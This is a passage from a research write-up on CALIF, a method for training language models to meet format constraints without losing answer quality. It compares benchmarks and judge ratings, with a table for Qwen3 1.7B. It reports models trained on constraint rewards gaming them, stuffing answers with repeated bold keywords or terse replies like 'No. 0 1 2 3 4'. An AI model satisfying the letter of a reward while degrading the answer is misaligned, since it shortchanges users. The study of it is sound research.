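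Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 34.6%, with quality at 4.6 compared with 4.5 for the starting models. This was a little under half the gain from ordinary constraint training, but without the loss of quality. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not work as well. For Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning, a penalty strong enough to restore quality raised constraint satisfaction by only 0.8 points over the starting model, compared with 6.6 for CALIF.

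Yoon and colleagues also used three rubric-based benchmarks, AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, which score answers against a list of criteria for each prompt. These criteria include content, style and usefulness as well as format. Nine measures in five settings gave 45 comparisons with the starting models. CALIF scored higher than the starting model in 40 of them, and ordinary constraint training did so in 14.

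For example, Tülu 3's accuracy on ComplexBench's criteria for usefulness and factual accuracy fell from 58.9% to 50.0% with constraint training, but was 58.6% with CALIF. Both methods raised its accuracy on the format criteria, which are closest to the training constraints, from 51.4% to about 55%. The 45 comparisons are not independent, since several measures come from the same answers, but the gap between 40 and 14 is too wide to depend on a few close results.

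### Lost content or a dislike of short answers

Constraint training can shorten answers a great deal, so a judge that favours long answers could exaggerate the harm. The prompt that Yoon and colleagues used for rating quality makes this more likely, because it asks whether the answer covers the topic thoroughly and in enough detail. These are their results for Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning, including two partial versions of CALIF:

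| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint reward alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Direct reward for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

The lowest-rated answers were by far the longest, so the judge was not simply rewarding length. They were full of repeated phrases. Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar case in which the user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the prompt also required at least 972 words and several keywords. The model filled its answer with five of the required words, repeated in bold.

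Shorter answers don't necessarily score lower either. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a general reward model. With GRPO, the model's answers became 44% shorter, but its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 69.4% to 72.2%. The fall in Tülu 3's AlpacaEval 2 score is also hard to attribute to length, since that score is length-controlled.

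Using different judges gives some further reassurance. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate answers from leading models and averaged their scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The models that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality when the researchers added a constraint.

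The judges were models from three developers, so one judge's preference for its own outputs is unlikely to explain these losses. But they all used the same rating prompt, which emphasizes detail, and the main training experiments relied on GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

The ratings may also count some unavoidable compromises as losses, because the judge scores the answer against the request without its constraint. Even a skilled writer would produce a worse tiramisu recipe if no word could be repeated. CALIF shows that the small Qwen model could meet more constraints without losing quality on average, but it still met far fewer than the model trained on constraints alone. Some of the remaining constraints may be impossible to meet without making the answer worse.

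The missing definitions and explanations show that much of the loss is real, but its exact size is uncertain. To help measure the effect of length, a developer could ask the untrained Qwen model to answer the same requests in about 150 tokens, without the other constraints, and have the same judge rate the results. If those answers scored close to 4, brevity would explain little of the fall to 2.16. If they scored close to 2, most of the fall could come from the judge's preference for detail, and the developer would need people to decide whether the short answers were good enough.
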